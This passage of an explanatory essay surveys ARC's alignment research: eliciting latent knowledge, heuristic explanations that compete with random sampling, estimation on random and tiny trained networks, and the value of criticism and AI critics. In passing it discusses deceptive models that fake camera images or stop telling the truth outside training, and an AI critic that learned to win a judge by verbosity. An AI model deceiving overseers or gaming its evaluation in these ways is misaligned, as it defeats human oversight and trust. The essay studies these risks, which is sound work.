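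Some explanations are also too general to be useful. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the staff are competent and their job is to put it there. Someone could likewise explain the camera's picture of a diamond by saying that the vault's AI is competent and its goal is to make the camera show one. This is true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture, so the owner can't use it to tell which happened.

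Matolcsi was working as a breaker, but he mostly described missing pieces rather than counterexamples, because the plan wasn't yet precise enough to break. He compared the plan to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another planned the road in New York. By his account, people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success. He put the chance at approximately zero, though he thought the work might well produce a useful technique along the way.

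An ARC researcher replied that the best case for the work didn't depend on the whole plan. The researcher argued that a formal framework for heuristic arguments would probably be useful for something if people could convincingly apply it to neural networks, and that ARC could deal with brute regularities afterwards. Matolcsi answered that any framework good enough to be useful would already have to deal with brute regularities. After discussing this with others, the researcher decided that Matolcsi was basically right, since any model realistic enough to be worth aligning will have learned from real-world data. The researcher still thought it would be easier to develop the explanations first, but now saw a case for working on both problems in parallel.

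### Competing with random sampling

During 2025 ARC settled on a more specific goal, which Eric Neyman explains in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Anyone can estimate a network's average output by running it on N random inputs and taking the mean. The expected squared error is then:

(variance of the outputs) / N

ARC's matching sampling principle is that, given a suitable explanation, some method of analysing a network can do at least as well as running it N times, in about the same time. Neyman writes that ARC previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough.

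The method also has to be mechanistic, a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it has to work from the structure of the network and can't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a program with 2ⁿ possible inputs has an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method gives only 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred observed outputs and keeps the average of 0 for the untested inputs. A deceptive model would also behave the same way on every input people try, which is a reason to accept an estimate that looks perverse. If the program does always output 1, there should be an explanation, and the method can give the right answer once it has that explanation.

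ARC's first statement of the principle had a loophole of the sort a breaker looks for. The explanation could contain the correct average for the method to output, without explaining anything about the network. Neyman closes the loophole by requiring the method to give good answers, on average, to randomly chosen questions about the network, because a short explanation can't list all of those answers in advance.

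In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC used this framework to answer Matolcsi. ARC no longer plans to treat any purely computational fact as inexplicable. In 2025 its researchers had thought they might have to accept without explanation that a chess model values a queen at nine pawns. This was alarming because someone could then accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way. They now think they should be able to calculate from the model how much less often it beats a given opponent after losing its queen, and to do this more accurately than by playing out the games. Only facts about data from the outside world, like what usually follows "Barack", have to come from observation.

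The researcher also thinks that ARC no longer needs capacity allocation to explain a model. The explanation covers all the structure that the model has learned, and may be about as large as the model. Any remaining detail has no structure to explain, so the estimation method works it out on request, more accurately with more computing time. Nobody therefore has to choose in advance which behaviour deserves an explanation.

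ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside world to learn by observation. The researcher proposes preferring simple ones. A few parameters are enough to record that "Obama" follows "Barack", but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated a fact as the model itself. This is a good reason not to accept the model's good behaviour as an unexplained regularity, but it is untested, and ARC has put little work into it so far. The researcher denied that this was a shell game, arguing that ARC is working on the hardest part first, but conceded that the changes make the plan look much more ambitious. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

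### Random networks and tiny trained ones

ARC has met its new standard for some networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the inputs' averages, covariances and similar measures for larger groups of numbers. They then calculate how each layer changes these statistics, through to the output, without running any inputs through the network.

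They proved that for networks with a fixed number of layers, sampling needs more computation than their best method, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers only certain activation functions (the simple operations a network applies between layers) and fairly precise estimates. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of over 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, which ARC cares about most.

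According to AIcrowd, the method gets worse as networks get deeper. AIcrowd and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are running a contest to improve it, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026). The wider family of techniques may be useful even if the alignment plan fails, since ARC has also applied them to random logical formulas and to a standard problem about random matrices.

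Training gives a network structure, and ARC has made much less progress there. In the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026), Hilton presents a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest one he analyses has 10 parameters and a list of only two numbers, x₀ and x₁. In the regions where it can go wrong, its choice depends on whether this quantity is positive:

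a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

In the correct rule, a₀ and a₁ are equal, and in the trained network they agree to within about one part in 2,000. The network therefore makes a mistake only when the two numbers are almost the same, which happens about once in 13,000 tries. ARC worked this out with a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

Checking each region separately becomes impractical as networks grow, because the number of regions rises exponentially with depth. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters. It doesn't fully understand one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. Hilton showed that some of its neurons track the largest number so far, and that others do the same but leave one number out. He couldn't turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling,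 and says that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

A model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger than that. ARC hopes the right method will scale along with training, so that size alone won't matter much. Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

### Which advances came from criticism

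Christiano and his colleagues arrived at ELK by finding ways the camera plan and its successors could fail, so criticism clearly produced the problem. It also produced the human simulator, which other researchers turned into a theorem in 2026. The new debate protocols similarly came from criticism, since they address an objection that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020.

The influence of criticism on ARC's later work is harder to trace, but one objection seems to have shaped its plan. The objection, that a human simulator could be obfuscated, defeated several entries in the ELK contest. If training could obfuscate a whole network as thoroughly as most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

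Matolcsi's objections changed at least one ARC researcher's mind about what to work on, and the 2026 reply addresses them one by one. But Winer mostly credits the clearer plan to concrete mathematical problems, which led to a better understanding of the big picture and then to more mathematics. The algorithm for random networks developed from a technique in an appendix to ARC's 2022 paper, not from a search for a counterexample.

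Criticism seems to have helped ARC see what a solution would have to handle, but to have helped much less in finding the techniques. That is still useful, but nobody knows what the same people would have found if they had spent those years on experiments. Christiano now thinks that he underrated scientific understanding in 2016, and that it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods.

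### Whether researchers avoid the hard problems

John Wentworth was much more negative about the whole field in his December 2024 postmortem. He compared alignment researchers to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his view, people who try the hard problems tend to get stuck and then leave or switch to something easier, until most of the field is working on tractable problems that don't matter much for survival. If he is right, a method that finds a fatal flaw in every plan could make this worse, because newcomers may conclude that the hard problems are hopeless.

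It is unclear whether this complaint applies to ARC. It has worked for five years on what it considers the core of the problem, changing its approach instead of settling for an easier goal. But a network with random weights contains no learned behavior that could be hidden, so a critic could say that studying one is a perfect example of choosing what is easy to study over what matters. Matolcsi similarly feared that the tiny trained networks might let ARC avoid the questions that worried him most.

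AIcrowd describes random networks as the base case, where researchers can develop tools they will later need for trained ones. This is a sensible way to begin, but the claim that the tools will be useful for trained networks would be more convincing if they started working on them. Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem about turning a network's structure into a better estimate, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

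### Judging research without feedback

This kind of work can be hard to judge even from the inside. Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC and came away thinking its central idea was confused. ARC wanted one theory that covered both statistical guesses and logical proofs, and he thought the two had nothing deep in common.

In 2025 Vaintrob wrote that he had been partly wrong. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had helped him see why the no-coincidence principle mattered. Suppose a program searches for exceptions to a mathematical theorem and outputs 1 only if it finds one. It always outputs 0 because the theorem is true. A complete account of why programs behave surprisingly would therefore have to include proofs as well as statistics. He still thinks the strongest versions of the principle must fail, because some true statements have no proof and some programs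 hide their workings behind a secret key.

Vaintrob's colleagues at ARC had told him about the principle, and he had tried and failed to understand it. Matolcsi, who stayed there for more than a year, says he never fully understood Christiano's thinking either. When capable people working on a plan can't tell whether it makes sense, a vague feeling that it is doomed is weak evidence against it. But it doesn't help the case for the plan if only a few people can follow the argument for it.

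The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that conceptual alignment research is hard to evaluate in general. Evaluating it depends mostly on people thinking about it, and researchers still disagree about which existing work is good. Other kinds of research have stronger checks. A team trying to raise a benchmark score can see whether the score went up, and empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

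Carlsmith is interested in this because he hopes AI systems will take over much of alignment research. To train an AI to do good research, developers must be able to recognise it. Otherwise the AI may learn to produce work that merely impresses them, or they may be unable to judge what it produces. People trust a human colleague's work partly because they have reason to think the colleague is honestly trying, and such evidence is harder to get about an AI. Carlsmith therefore suggests starting with research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs, and using the results to get better at evaluating the rest.

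The builder and breaker give conceptual research some of the feedback it lacks, since a good counterexample can end an argument much as a failed experiment can. But the players still have to judge whether a failure story is plausible, and they learn little when nobody finds one. ARC's new goal gives much better feedback, because anyone can run an algorithm and see whether it beats sampling. The claim that beating sampling would help align a powerful AI still rests on conceptual argument. Christiano describes how it might help, for example by predicting that a model will stop telling the truth once it no longer believes it is in training, but he admits that others shouldn't find it obvious that this solves the heart of the problem.

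### AI systems as critics

AI systems could supply far more criticism than people have time for, but the evidence that they are good critics comes mostly from questions with known answers. The mathematics critic that Kenton and colleagues trained helped the judge, but in early runs it learned to win by writing at length. The researchers could see this because they had an answer key. There is no answer key for whether an alignment plan would work, so a critic trained on people's verdicts about such plans could pick up the same habit without anyone noticing.

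ARC's researchers already use AI extensively for technical work, and in August 2026 ARC was looking for someone to lead its automation. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects AI to help less with conceptual questions. He thinks its conceptual research may remain "slop" geared to short-term performance, and that people may struggle to understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them.

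Weak objections also take time to answer. Suppose an AI critic raises 200 objections to a plan, five of them are sound, and a person needs an hour to assess each one. The person then spends 40 hours of work for each sound objection. That may be worthwhile if the five would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but not if any experienced breaker would have raised them in the first afternoon.

Researchers could measure this by giving AI critics plans with known flaws. For example, they could ask models trained before the correction to the prover-estimator theorem to find the error in the early version, and count how many false errors the models also report. Finding an unstated assumption, like the camera plan's assumption that a future which looks good is good, would be a harder and more relevant test. That test would need new plans, because current models will have been trained on text about the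 old ones.
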